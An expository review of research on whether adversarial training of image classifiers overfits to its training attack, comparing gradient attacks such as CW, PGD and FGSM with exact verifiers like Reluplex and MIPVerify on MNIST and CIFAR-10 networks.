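If a hardened network had overfitted, training could have distorted its gradients so that CW found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.18 when the nearest were really at 0.05, hardly further away than on the normal network. Anyone who tested it with CW alone would get the same 0.18 as Carlini and colleagues did, and would conclude that training had made the network about four times as robust. The exact search would expose the mistake by finding examples 72% closer than CW's.

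On the hardened network, the exact search improved on CW's distances by 11.2%, slightly less than on the normal network. CW misses the nearest example on both networks, and adversarial training did not make this noticeably worse. CW also estimated the defence's benefit accurately. The hardened network was 4.3 times as robust as the normal one by CW's distances and 4.2 times by the exact distances.

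The rise in the minimal distance alone proves that the network became more robust in these cases, since no attack can find an example closer than the nearest one. The similar gap is a separate finding, about whether CW exaggerates the improvement. If the closest example CW found on the hardened network had been at 0.24 while the true distance was still 0.165, training would have helped just as much, but the improvement measured with CW would have been 5.7 times.

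Neither finding directly measures overfitting to PGD, the attack used in training. CW uses a different loss and search method, so it might still succeed against a network that had learned to resist only PGD. The CW gap would then stay small even though PGD greatly overstated the network's robustness. Comparing PGD's own distances with the exact ones on both networks would detect this. The CW comparison is better at detecting masking that affects gradient attacks in general, because misleading gradients could make both CW and PGD fail but would not stop Reluplex.

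### When the starting point matters

The search starts from the CW example to save time. If Reluplex finishes, starting from a poor attack's example would give the same result to within the tolerance of 0.001. In the earlier example, a search from an upper bound of 1.0 instead of 0.20 would still end at 0.14, but it would need ten questions instead of eight. The questions take a lot of computation, and those about large distances tend to be the hardest to answer, so a close start makes the search more likely to finish.

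The starting point does affect the result of a search that times out, because the search then returns the closest example found so far. If Reluplex has not improved on the CW example it started from, it returns that example, and the recorded gap is zero however far CW was from the true minimum. If the search in the example had timed out after its first query, it would have reported a distance of 0.20 and a gap of zero, when the true gap was 30%.

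On the normal network, 52 of the 90 L-infinity searches timed out, compared with 9 on the hardened one. If the table's percentages are averages over cases, they imply an average improvement of about 1.9% in the timeouts on the normal network and about 0.9% in those on the hardened one. Most of these searches must then have stopped close to where they began.

For this reason the all-cases figures for the two networks cannot be compared. Among the searches that finished, the exact search improved on CW by 11.6% on both the normal network and the hardened one. Across all cases the improvements were 6.0% and 10.6%, but timeouts had lowered the first figure far more than the second. The difference between them therefore does not show that adversarial training widened the gap between CW and the exact search, as overfitting would.

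Oddly, the hardened network was much easier to verify. Carlini and colleagues considered whether adversarial training had made it more linear, with fewer ReLU units that switch on or off. They counted the units that changed state between each image and its adversarial example, and found no statistically significant difference between the two networks. This is also weak evidence against the kind of overfitting in which sharp bends near each image keep an attack from finding adversarial examples. A network with many more bends should have more units that switch, especially when its adversarial examples are four times as far away.

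### Which cases finished

Restricting the comparison to finished searches removes the bias from timeouts, but the finished searches are not a random sample. On the normal network, CW's mean distance was 0.042 in the 38 cases that finished. The mean over all 90 was 0.063, so it must have been about 0.078 in the 52 that timed out. Reluplex therefore tended to finish where the adversarial example was close, probably because fewer ReLU units can switch within a small region. The 35 shared cases are mostly cases where the normal network was unusually easy to fool.

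The hardened network is more robust even after allowing for this selection. In the worst case, where the minimal distance was zero in all nine cases that timed out on the hardened network, its mean over the 90 cases would still be 81 × 0.193 / 90, or 0.174. The true mean for the normal network is at most 0.061, because every adversarial example the search found is real. Adversarial training therefore raised the mean minimal distance across all 90 cases by a factor of at least 2.8.

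The finding about the gap is less secure. On the hardened network, selection makes little difference, because the exact search improved on CW by 11.2% in the 35 shared cases and by about 12.0% in the other 46 that finished. On the normal network, the gap is unknown for the 52 cases that timed out. If CW did better in those than in the cases that finished, with a gap of, say, 5%, the gap over all 90 would be about 8%, and adversarial training would have widened it. If CW did worse in them, training would have narrowed it.

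The 35 shared cases also aren't independent. They come from at most ten images, and Carlini and colleagues noticed that when CW did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for many of the others. A different choice of images could easily move the average by several percentage points, so the difference between 12.3% and 11.2% is too small to mean anything. It's also within the precision of the search, since a tolerance of 0.001 is 2.6% of the normal network's mean distance.

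### Where the hardened network did badly

In 7 of the 35 shared cases, the exact search proves that adversarial training made the network easier to fool, reducing the minimal distance by 12.8% on average. The proven improvement is therefore in the average, not in every case. The reductions may have nothing to do with overfitting. The Mądry recipe lowers an average loss and doesn't require the boundary to move away from every image in the direction of every label, and a network this small may have been unable to gain distance in some directions without losing it in others.

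CW's worst results are more relevant to overfitting. For the image of a 9 on the hardened network, the exact search improved on CW by between 21% and 47%, depending on the target label. When Carlini and colleagues examined extreme cases like this, they found that for most targets the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example, so CW ended in a worse local minimum. Gradient descent did find the nearest example when they moved the starting point a small step towards it, but moving the starting point at random did not help much.

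That result makes random starts less reassuring. Carlini and colleagues take their averages as support for Mądry and colleagues' first-order conjecture, since CW usually came close to the optimum. But the image of the 9 has a nearby adversarial example that following gradients failed to find, and random steps did not generally fix such failures. One image can't show whether adversarial training caused the problem or how common it is. An average gap of 11% could mean a small gap on most images and a large one on a few, and an attacker who can choose the image would choose one of those few.

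### What a very small network can show

The test used only one network of each kind. Training usually starts from random weights, so a second pair of networks might have had different gaps. The size of the networks is a more serious limitation.

Carlini and colleagues argue that testing a defence on a small network is still useful. Their method applies to any defence, even one designed for large networks, because it needs only a small network trained the same way. They expect that a defence which fails on large datasets will probably also fail on a small one, where the exact search can expose the failure. On this view, passing the small test is a reason to trust the defence more at full size, although the proof doesn't extend to the larger network.

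This seems reasonable for a defence that doesn't work, but it is less convincing for attack overfitting. Only a sufficiently flexible network can reach the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues describe. A network with 72 hidden neurons may pass the test because it is too simple to overfit in this way. The larger networks that people want to defend are more flexible, and so more able to overfit like this.

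The small network was also not very robust. Mądry and colleagues argued that their method needs a network with enough capacity. The mean minimal distance of 0.165 on the hardened network is well below their MNIST budget of 0.3, so an attacker with that budget could still produce the target label in many of the 35 cases. The test therefore shows that CW found most of the weakness in an imperfect defence, but not whether a network that appears to resist nearly all attacks within the budget really does.

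### The claims in the two versions of the paper

The first version of the paper, *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, appeared in September 2017. It concluded that adversarial training does not overfit to one attack "as long as the attack is strong". The experiment could not establish this general rule, because Carlini and colleagues ran the exact search on only one adversarially trained network, whose training attack was PGD. To support the condition that the attack must be strong, they would also have needed to find a wider gap with the exact search on a network trained on a weak attack such as FGSM.

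Carlini and colleagues issued the second version in 2018 as a technical report titled *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. By then, the question had become more pressing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking. The Mądry recipe was among the strongest of the ICLR defences, but it could have survived either because it made networks more robust or because nobody had yet found the right attack.

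In the second version, they say that they "found no evidence of overfitting" in the Mądry recipe. They think Tramèr and colleagues settled the question for weak attacks, but they leave open whether training on strong attacks protects against all attacks or only current ones. They also limit their results to the networks and inputs they tested. This narrower claim fits the evidence better than the general rule in the first version, although the paragraph is still headed "Training on iterative attacks does not overfit".

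The second version also makes a stronger claim, that the defence increased the robustness of small networks "against all future attacks". This is correct for the mean distance in the tested cases, because no attack can find an adversarial example where Reluplex has proved that there is none. Experiments with attacks alone could not have justified the claim. But the proof covers ten images and one norm on one network, and it excludes the seven cases that got worse.

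### A larger repeat with a different result

The most direct check on the 2017 result is *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023), which compared attack distances with exact distances on 2,241 images from MNIST and 2,269 from CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi knew of only one similar study, the one by Carlini and colleagues. They wanted to know whether attacks are accurate enough to substitute for exact verification. They were not studying overfitting, but they made the comparison on networks with and without PGD training.

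Marro and Lombardi used three network designs for each dataset, with about 2,000 to 80,000 weights. They attacked every image with seven methods: CW, PGD, FGSM, the basic iterative method, two other gradient attacks (DeepFool and Brendel & Bethge) and random noise. They kept the closest adversarial example found, then ran an exact solver, MIPVerify. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured MIPVerify as 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Like the 2017 search, this one started from the distances the attacks had reached. But Marro and Lombardi dropped every case in which the solver failed to reach the exact optimum, so timeouts could not make the gap between the attacks and the optimum look smaller. All distances are in L-infinity, and any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

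The gap in their results is the percentage by which the mean attack distance exceeds the mean exact distance.

| Network | Gap, normal training | Gap, PGD training | Solved exactly, normal | Solved exactly, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.51% | 2.48% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| MNIST B | 3.38% | 4.34% | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| MNIST C | 4.52% | 8.76% | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.62% | 4.42% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
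| CIFAR-10 B | 1.44% | 3.17% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.11% | 3.10% | 100% | 100% |

PGD training widened the gap in all six designs, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Carlini and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. With ten images and a gap of 11% or 12% for CW alone, their study could not have detected a change of one to four percentage points.

Selection explains at most some of the difference. The solver finished more often on the PGD-trained networks, as Reluplex had, so the normal networks may have lost more of their difficult cases. But on the smallest CIFAR-10 design it solved every case for both networks, and the gap still rose from 2.11% to 3.10%. When Marro and Lombardi repeated the attacks with faster settings, the gap on that design again rose, from 2.06% to 3.12%.

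PGD training did widen the gap, but only slightly. On the MNIST C network, which has the widest gap, a mean attack distance of 0.100 would correspond to a true mean of 0.092. If PGD training had left the gap unchanged, the true mean would be 0.096. By contrast, the attack distance in the imaginary overfitted network above exceeds the true one by 260%. The PGD-trained networks were nearly as robust as the attacks suggested, although the attacks overstated their robustness a little more than they did for normal networks.

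It's not clear that overfitting to PGD caused even this. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the image, so an attack has a larger region to search and more chances to settle in the wrong place. That could widen the gap even if training didn't damage the gradients. A third set of networks provides some evidence for a cause other than PGD. Marro and Lombardi trained these on PGD as well, but added a loss term for the ReLU units and then pruned small weights. On the CIFAR-10 A design, the gap was 0.26%, compared with 1.62% for normal training, and on CIFAR-10 B it was also slightly smaller. On the other four designs it was wider than for normal training. PGD training therefore doesn't always widen the gap, but the extra steps lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, these networks classified only 32% to 37% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 48% to 56% for the normally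 trained ones.

Using seven attacks also affects the comparison with 2017. Averaged over all the MNIST networks, the combined attacks overstated the exact distance by 4.1%, compared with 17.5% for CW alone and 11.0% for PGD alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination overstated it by 2.2%, CW by 10.7% and PGD by 19.4%. Each attack misses close examples that another one finds, so an evaluation that relies on either CW or PGD can overstate a network's robustness by 10% or 20% even if the network hasn't overfitted to that attack. These single-attack averages include networks with and without adversarial training, so they don't show whether PGD overstates the distance most on networks trained against it.

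## Exact verification of larger networks

The exact searches described so far measured a distance for each image. Mądry and colleagues instead reported the share of test images that a network classifies correctly at a fixed budget, and an exact verifier can check that figure directly. Tjeng and colleagues did this with MIPVerify on networks with 400 to about 107,000 hidden units; the network in the 2017 test had 72. MIPVerify turns a network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

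### Encoding a ReLU unit

Take one ReLU unit with input x and output y = max(x, 0). Suppose x must lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u whatever the attacker does within the budget. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and y = x. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Tjeng and colleagues call both kinds of unit stable, and a linear program can handle them as they are. Only an unstable unit, with l below 0 and u above it, needs an extra variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

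y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

Suppose l = −2 and u = 3. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, which together with the first gives y = x.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which finds the smallest and largest value that each unit's input could take. Suppose a first-layer unit computes 4p − 3q − 1 from two pixels with values p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, its input lies between −0.3 and 1.1, so it is unstable. With a budget of 0.05, its input lies between 0.05 and 0.75, so it is always on. In deeper layers these ranges become too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores that the units feeding a layer all depend on the same pixels. When interval arithmetic can't show that a unit is always on or always off, Tjeng and colleagues compute tighter bounds with a linear program, which takes longer.

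The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. This relaxation permits some outputs that the real network can't produce. In the example above, a unit with input 0 could output as much as 1.2 (at a = 0.4), although its true output is 0. If even the relaxed problem has no adversarial example, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks an unstable unit, tries it both on and off, and repeats this with other units until it has an answer.

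### Proven bounds on the error

For each test image, the solver looks for a permitted change that gives some wrong label a higher score than the correct one. It either finds such a change, proves that there is none, or reaches the time limit, which Tjeng and colleagues set at 20 minutes. The fraction of images with a known adversarial example is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and adding the unresolved images gives an upper bound. For example, if the solver finds adversarial examples for 421 of 10,000 images and leaves another 300 unresolved, the worst-case error is between 4.21% and 7.21%.

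PGD gives only a lower bound on adversarial error. On every network Tjeng and colleagues tested, the solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded and for some on which it had failed.

Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks that were trained on PGD examples: a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a small convolutional network with 4,804 units. They also verified convolutional networks of the same design that were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. These are a useful comparison because they weren't trained on PGD examples and so can't have overfitted to them.

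Xiao, Tjeng and others later trained the same convolutional design against PGD, adding a penalty on unstable units to make the network easier to verify. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reprints those results with the share of images on which verification timed out, so both bounds can be calculated.

The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly when unaltered but some permitted change can make the network misclassify it.

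| MNIST network and training | Budget | Error, unaltered images | Error under PGD | Proven worst-case error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Convolutional, PGD | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| Convolutional, PGD with penalty | 0.1 | 1.32% | 4.87% | 5.62–5.67% | 17–18% |
| Convolutional, PGD with penalty | 0.3 | 2.67% | 7.95% | 18.30–19.32% | 66–68% |
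| Convolutional, upper bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional, upper bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional, upper bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

Among the PGD-trained networks in the table, the exact error is known only for the fully connected one. PGD missed 71 of that network's 572 attackable images, or 12%. It missed 11% on the convolutional network trained on an upper bound, so this comparison shows no sign of overfitting. The evidence is limited because the fully connected network was trained with a budget of 0.15 but tested at only 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues also penalised large weights when training both PGD networks, so neither followed the Mądry recipe exactly. For the PGD-trained convolutional network without the ReLU penalty, time-outs leave the range for the exact error too wide to draw any conclusion about its gap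 from the PGD error.

At a budget of 0.3, by contrast, PGD put the accuracy of the PGD-trained network at 92.05%, when the true figure is at most 81.70%. More than 1,000 of the 10,000 test images therefore have an adversarial example within the budget that PGD failed to find. PGD missed about two thirds of the attackable images, compared with 21% on a network of the same design trained on an upper bound. Overfitting to PGD would produce this pattern.

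This does not prove overfitting, because the two networks differ in other ways. Different teams ran the two PGD attacks, possibly with different settings, and the penalty on unstable units could have affected the search. The upper-bound network is also much less accurate, even on unaltered images, and may have weaknesses that are easier to find.

Most of the defence's benefit is real even if the whole difference is overfitting. The solver proved that 80.68% of test images have no adversarial example within 0.3. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), a normally trained network misclassified 99.63% of images under PGD at the same budget.

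### Adversarial examples near the edge of the budget

A gap of ten percentage points in accuracy can be consistent with Marro and Lombardi's results, in which the attacks overstated distances by less than 9% even on the worst PGD-trained network, because a small error in distance can cause a large error in accuracy. If an attack's examples are always 9% further away than the nearest ones, then at a budget of 0.3 it will miss every image with a minimal adversarial distance between about 0.275 and 0.3. The error in accuracy will be large if many images fall in that range.

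Tjeng and colleagues found direct evidence that PGD is less likely to succeed when the nearest adversarial example is close to the limit of the budget. For four networks trained on an upper bound, they grouped the test images by minimal adversarial distance and counted how often PGD succeeded from a single random start. It nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. They reason that few starting points lead to an adversarial example when the nearest one is only just within the budget. PGD also did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets, even on images with the same minimal distance. This may account for some of the increase in missed images between 0.1 and 0.3.

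They point out that someone could exploit this to make a network look robust by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget. PGD training may do something similar by accident. Once PGD stops finding an adversarial example for an image, training pushes the boundary outward less strongly, so it could leave many images with a minimal distance slightly below the budget. The network would then have overfitted to PGD without distorting its gradients. Its robustness at a slightly smaller budget would be real, and running PGD at a slightly larger budget should expose the weakness. Neither Tjeng and colleagues nor Jia and Rinard report the distances for PGD-trained networks needed to test this.

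Gowal and colleagues ran PGD on one MNIST image of an 8 with a perturbation budget of 0.1, using 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified every result as an 8, but an exact solver found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a 2. They plotted the loss on a plane through the original image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's example, and found that the solver's example lay in a corner of the permitted region.

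They give two reasons why PGD missed it. Unless PGD's steps become small enough, the projection can make it bounce from edge to edge of the permitted region without reaching the corner. The gradients were also misleading, because over much of the plane they pointed towards PGD's endpoint.

This case shows that PGD can fail, but it doesn't show that networks overfit to PGD, because this network had never trained on PGD examples. Gowal and colleagues had trained it by interval bound propagation, which uses interval arithmetic to compute an upper bound on the loss and trains the network to reduce that bound.

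### Binarised networks

The best evidence that measured and true robustness can move in opposite directions comes from Jia and Rinard, who studied binarised networks. In these, each weight is −1 or 1 (or 0, if training removes it) and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. They can be verified much faster than ordinary networks, using a solver for true-or-false formulas. The proofs are also more secure, because verifiers for ordinary networks usually ignore rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Jia and Rinard note that these errors can be used to construct adversarial examples for networks that a verifier has certified as robust.

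A unit that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods need an artificial slope. The usual choice is the slope of a "hard tanh", a straight line that becomes flat beyond −1 and 1. Jia and Rinard also tried the smooth tanh curve and an adaptive version whose steepness they reset at the start of each training epoch to make PGD as successful as possible. They trained each network on PGD examples from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and used the verifier to determine its exact accuracy.

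| Artificial slope used in training | Accuracy under PGD | Exact accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tanh | 22.79% | 11.13% | 11.66 |
| Tanh | 24.98% | 14.70% | 10.28 |
| Adaptive | 24.69% | 20.08% | 4.61 |
| Adaptive, with examples from the verifier | 26.41% | 22.55% | 3.86 |

Switching from tanh to the adaptive slope lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.29 points but raised exact accuracy by 5.38, so choosing between the two networks by PGD accuracy would have meant picking the less robust one. PGD accuracy fell partly because Jia and Rinard tested each network with the slope used in its training, which exposed the adaptive network to a stronger attack. Exact accuracy doesn't depend on the slope used in the test, so its rise shows that a better search during training made the network more robust.

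For the network in the last row of the table, Jia and Rinard also used the exact verifier in training. During the final ten epochs, they ran it on images where PGD had failed to find an adversarial example, and trained on the ones it found. Exact accuracy rose by another 2.47 points, so PGD had been missing examples that were worth training on.

PGD accuracy can also stay the same while robustness changes. Two of their MNIST networks differed only in the strength of a penalty that makes verification faster. Both had 87.82% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, but their exact accuracies were 69.04% and 72.48%.

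These results support the theory that training against a weak search can leave a large attack gap, but it is less clear how far they apply to ordinary networks. A binarised network has no useful gradients of its own, so its design causes much of the masking before training begins. In an ordinary network, PGD follows the true gradient, and the masking would have to come from training.

### Correctable faults in PGD

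A better gradient attack can find some of the adversarial examples that PGD misses. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three faults that make a network look more robust than it is and suggests a remedy for each.

When a network is very confident, its cross-entropy loss can be so close to zero that the computer can't calculate a useful gradient. Defensive distillation caused a similar problem, but Lee and Chandrakasan found it in networks with no defence. They fix this by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, which gives a larger loss. On one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255, this cut accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. They gave the original attack extra random starts so both versions had the same number of attempts.

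The next fault comes from units that switch on or off during the attack. A ReLU unit that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, even if the change to the image will turn it on. In one network, an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units. Lee and Chandrakasan computed the gradient as if each unit had a smooth curve instead of a kink. This made a large difference to FGSM on some networks but usually changed accuracy under PGD by less than a percentage point. PGD takes smaller steps, which probably switch fewer units at a time.

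Running an attack for too few steps can also make a network look robust. A CIFAR-10 network trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights had 7.11% accuracy under five-step PGD, compared with 0.12% for a network without the penalty. With 100 steps, the first network's accuracy fell below 0.1%, so the penalty had only made adversarial examples slower to find.

None of these networks had adversarial training, so the faults can't result from overfitting to an attack. But the same faults could account for part of the gap on a PGD-trained network. Near-zero loss seems more likely to matter on MNIST, where such a network classifies most attacked images correctly, than on CIFAR-10, where its loss is often high.

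### Gaps caused by the verifier

The difference between PGD's error and a verifier's upper bound can overstate how many vulnerable images PGD misses. The upper bound also counts images that the verifier could not prove either robust or vulnerable, and many of these may be robust.

An approximate verifier can make PGD appear to miss far more adversarial examples than it does. For the fully connected network in the first table, PGD gave an error of 9.03%, while an earlier, approximate verifier gave an upper bound of 15.41% on the worst-case error, 6.38 percentage points higher. Tjeng and colleagues then computed the exact worst-case error, which was 9.74%. Missed adversarial examples therefore accounted for only 0.71 points of the gap, and the verifier's loose bound accounted for the other 5.67, almost nine tenths.

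Exact verifiers have the same problem when they run out of time. Xiao and others also trained a larger convolutional network, with about 48,000 hidden units, on PGD and the ReLU penalty. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 93.25% under PGD, but the verifier could prove an accuracy of only 59.6%. The solver timed out on 24.1% of images, which could explain most of the difference of nearly 34 points. The remaining 9.5 points or so are close to the gap on the smaller network. This figure is approximate because the verifier ran on only the first 1,000 test images. At a budget of 0.1, the verifier reached a result on all 1,000 and gave an exact accuracy of 95.6%, compared with 96.58% under PGD.

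For networks trained on PGD alone, the upper bound on error can be useless. Gowal and colleagues trained several by the Mądry recipe and ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, followed by an approximate method if the solver failed. They could prove no bound better than the trivial one of 100% error. Their best such network on MNIST had an error of 3.73% under PGD at a budget of 0.3, so they could establish only that its true error lay between 3.73% and 100%. A network they trained by interval bound propagation had a higher PGD error, 6.12%, but they could prove that its true error was at most 8.05%. The PGD-trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but they could not prove it.

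How loose a bound is also depends on how the network was trained. On small networks that had not been trained for verification, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best approximate methods could prove less than half of the true minimal distance. Gowal and colleagues trained a network to reduce the bound from interval arithmetic, one of the crudest methods. On that network, interval arithmetic gave a maximum error of 8.21% at 0.3, almost the same as the exact solver's 8.05%.

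In a sense, training had fitted that network to its verifier, much as a network might overfit to an attack. But the true worst-case loss can never exceed the verifier's upper bound, so training that lowers the bound strengthens a real guarantee, even if only one verifier can prove it.

### Why hardened networks can be easier to verify

Both Reluplex and Marro and Lombardi's solver tended to finish more often on adversarially trained networks than on normal ones. Tjeng and colleagues' explanation is that a robust network must respond only slightly to any input change within the budget, which pushes many of its ReLU units to stay on or off throughout the permitted region. The solver then has fewer units to test in both states.

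Their measurements show that the number of unstable units affects running time far more than network size does. All four networks were trained on MNIST with a perturbation budget of about 0.1.

| Network and training | Hidden units | Unstable units per image | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, PGD | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| Small convolutional, PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 s |
| Small convolutional, upper bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
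| Large convolutional, upper bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 s |

In the PGD-trained convolutional network, 89% of the units were stable on a typical image. But it had more than four times as many unstable units as the same design trained on an upper bound, and took nearly 40 times as long to verify. PGD training may make a network easier to verify than normal training does, but less so than training designed for verification. These counts include no normally trained network, so we can't tell from them how much of the stability came from adversarial training. The penalty on large weights may also have helped, since Tjeng and colleagues found that setting small weights to zero made another network much faster to verify.

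The switch counts from 2017 fit this explanation. They were similar on both networks, but the hardened network's adversarial examples were much further from the original inputs, so fewer of its units switched for a change of a given size.

The same property affects what exact verification can show about overfitting. If few units switch within the budget, the network is close to linear there, and its gradients are more likely to lead an attack to an adversarial example. A network with heavily distorted gradients would tend to have many unstable units, so the solver would tend to run out of time on it. Exact results are therefore easiest to obtain on the networks least likely to have overfitted in this way. The ten-point gap at a budget of 0.3 is harder to dismiss because it appeared on a network that Xiao and others had trained specifically to keep its units stable.

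## Training experiments: when weak attacks produce overfitting

Overfitting to PGD is hard to show, because few attacks search much better than PGD and exact verifiers can handle only small networks. But when a network is trained on a weaker attack, PGD can serve as the stronger test. Researchers have often run this experiment with FGSM as the training attack, and the overfitting can be so complete that the network resists nearly every FGSM example but no PGD examples.

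### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, replacing half of the images in each batch with FGSM examples. The network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered test images and 88.7% of those altered by FGSM with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, so the attack made the images easier to classify.

They call this label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the change it makes to an image depends on that label. A network can learn to read the label from that change.

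Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs with a score that is almost linear near each image, and a high score means "cat". FGSM lowers the score of every cat picture by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. It does the reverse to every dog picture. All the altered cats therefore carry the same faint pattern, and all the altered dogs carry its negative. In an image of 784 pixels with a budget of 0.3, the total of the positive-weight pixels minus the total of the others shifts by up to 235, down for cats and up for dogs, which is easy to detect.

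A deep network can exploit this pattern if training takes it to the degenerate minimum described earlier, but a linear classifier cannot, because FGSM always finds the worst-case perturbation for a linear model.

Label leaking had gone unnoticed in smaller experiments. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the correct label but misclassifies the matching example made without it. They re-examined the MNIST classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' work and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

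The leak disappeared when they used an iterative attack or a one-step attack that ignores the correct label. They also trained a network on a version of FGSM that uses the network's own predicted label. That network's accuracy under ordinary FGSM was 40.9%, compared with 85.3% for a network trained with the correct label and 37.9% for one with no adversarial training. This supports their explanation, but *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct label, and describes it as a natural result of adversarial training.

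Preventing the leak does not prevent overfitting. For their main experiments, Kurakin and colleagues switched to the one-step attack that aims at the least likely label. The trained network had 74.5% accuracy under this attack at a budget of 8, slightly below its accuracy on unaltered images, so nothing looked wrong. Under an iterative version of the same attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training.

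Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM training with PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. These are the results for the larger of their two network designs.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was no more robust to PGD than the normally trained network, although it scored far above the PGD-trained network when tested with FGSM. It was also more vulnerable to another network's FGSM examples than to its own. FGSM examples computed on a normally trained network cut its accuracy to 53.7%, while the PGD-trained network kept 85.6% against the same kind of attack. The FGSM-trained network had become robust to FGSM perturbations computed from its own gradients, but much less so to other perturbations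 of the same size.

FGSM is sometimes strong enough to train on. Madry and colleagues note that, at smaller perturbation budgets, it often finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

### A collapse within a few epochs

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, tracked accuracy under PGD during FGSM training and found that the network was fairly robust at first, then suddenly lost all its robustness. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to zero on the training images as well as on new ones, so the network has not simply memorised its training set. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* contrasts this collapse with robust overfitting, the gradual decline in robustness on test images that Rice and colleagues found in PGD training.

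In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with an FGSM budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23 (the 23rd pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. FGSM had therefore worked about as well as PGD for more than 20 epochs, and the network's robustness during that time was real. The two attacks' results diverged only when the network changed in a way that made FGSM fail.

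They measured this change with gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that region. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image was no longer useful for predicting the gradient a short distance away.

Pan tested a similar network every few dozen batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, less than a full epoch. Over the hundred batches around the collapse, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, so someone who was not running PGD would think the network was improving. A multi-step attack can also miss the collapse if it has too few steps. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to as much as 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

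Images lost their robustness at different times. Of the images that were robust at the start, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. The correct label tended to have only a small lead on these images. A second, independently trained network lost its robustness on the images in a broadly similar order.

### Two attacks that fail in different ways

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define the collapse as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training, which closely matches Carlini and colleagues' definition of attack overfitting. To test whether it happens only with FGSM, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. FGSM training collapsed around epoch 13. They then trained the same architecture on a single step of DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear and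 moves the image just past the estimated decision boundary. Accuracy under PGD began to fall between epochs 36 and 38 and reached zero at around epoch 65, while accuracy under one-step DeepFool rose.

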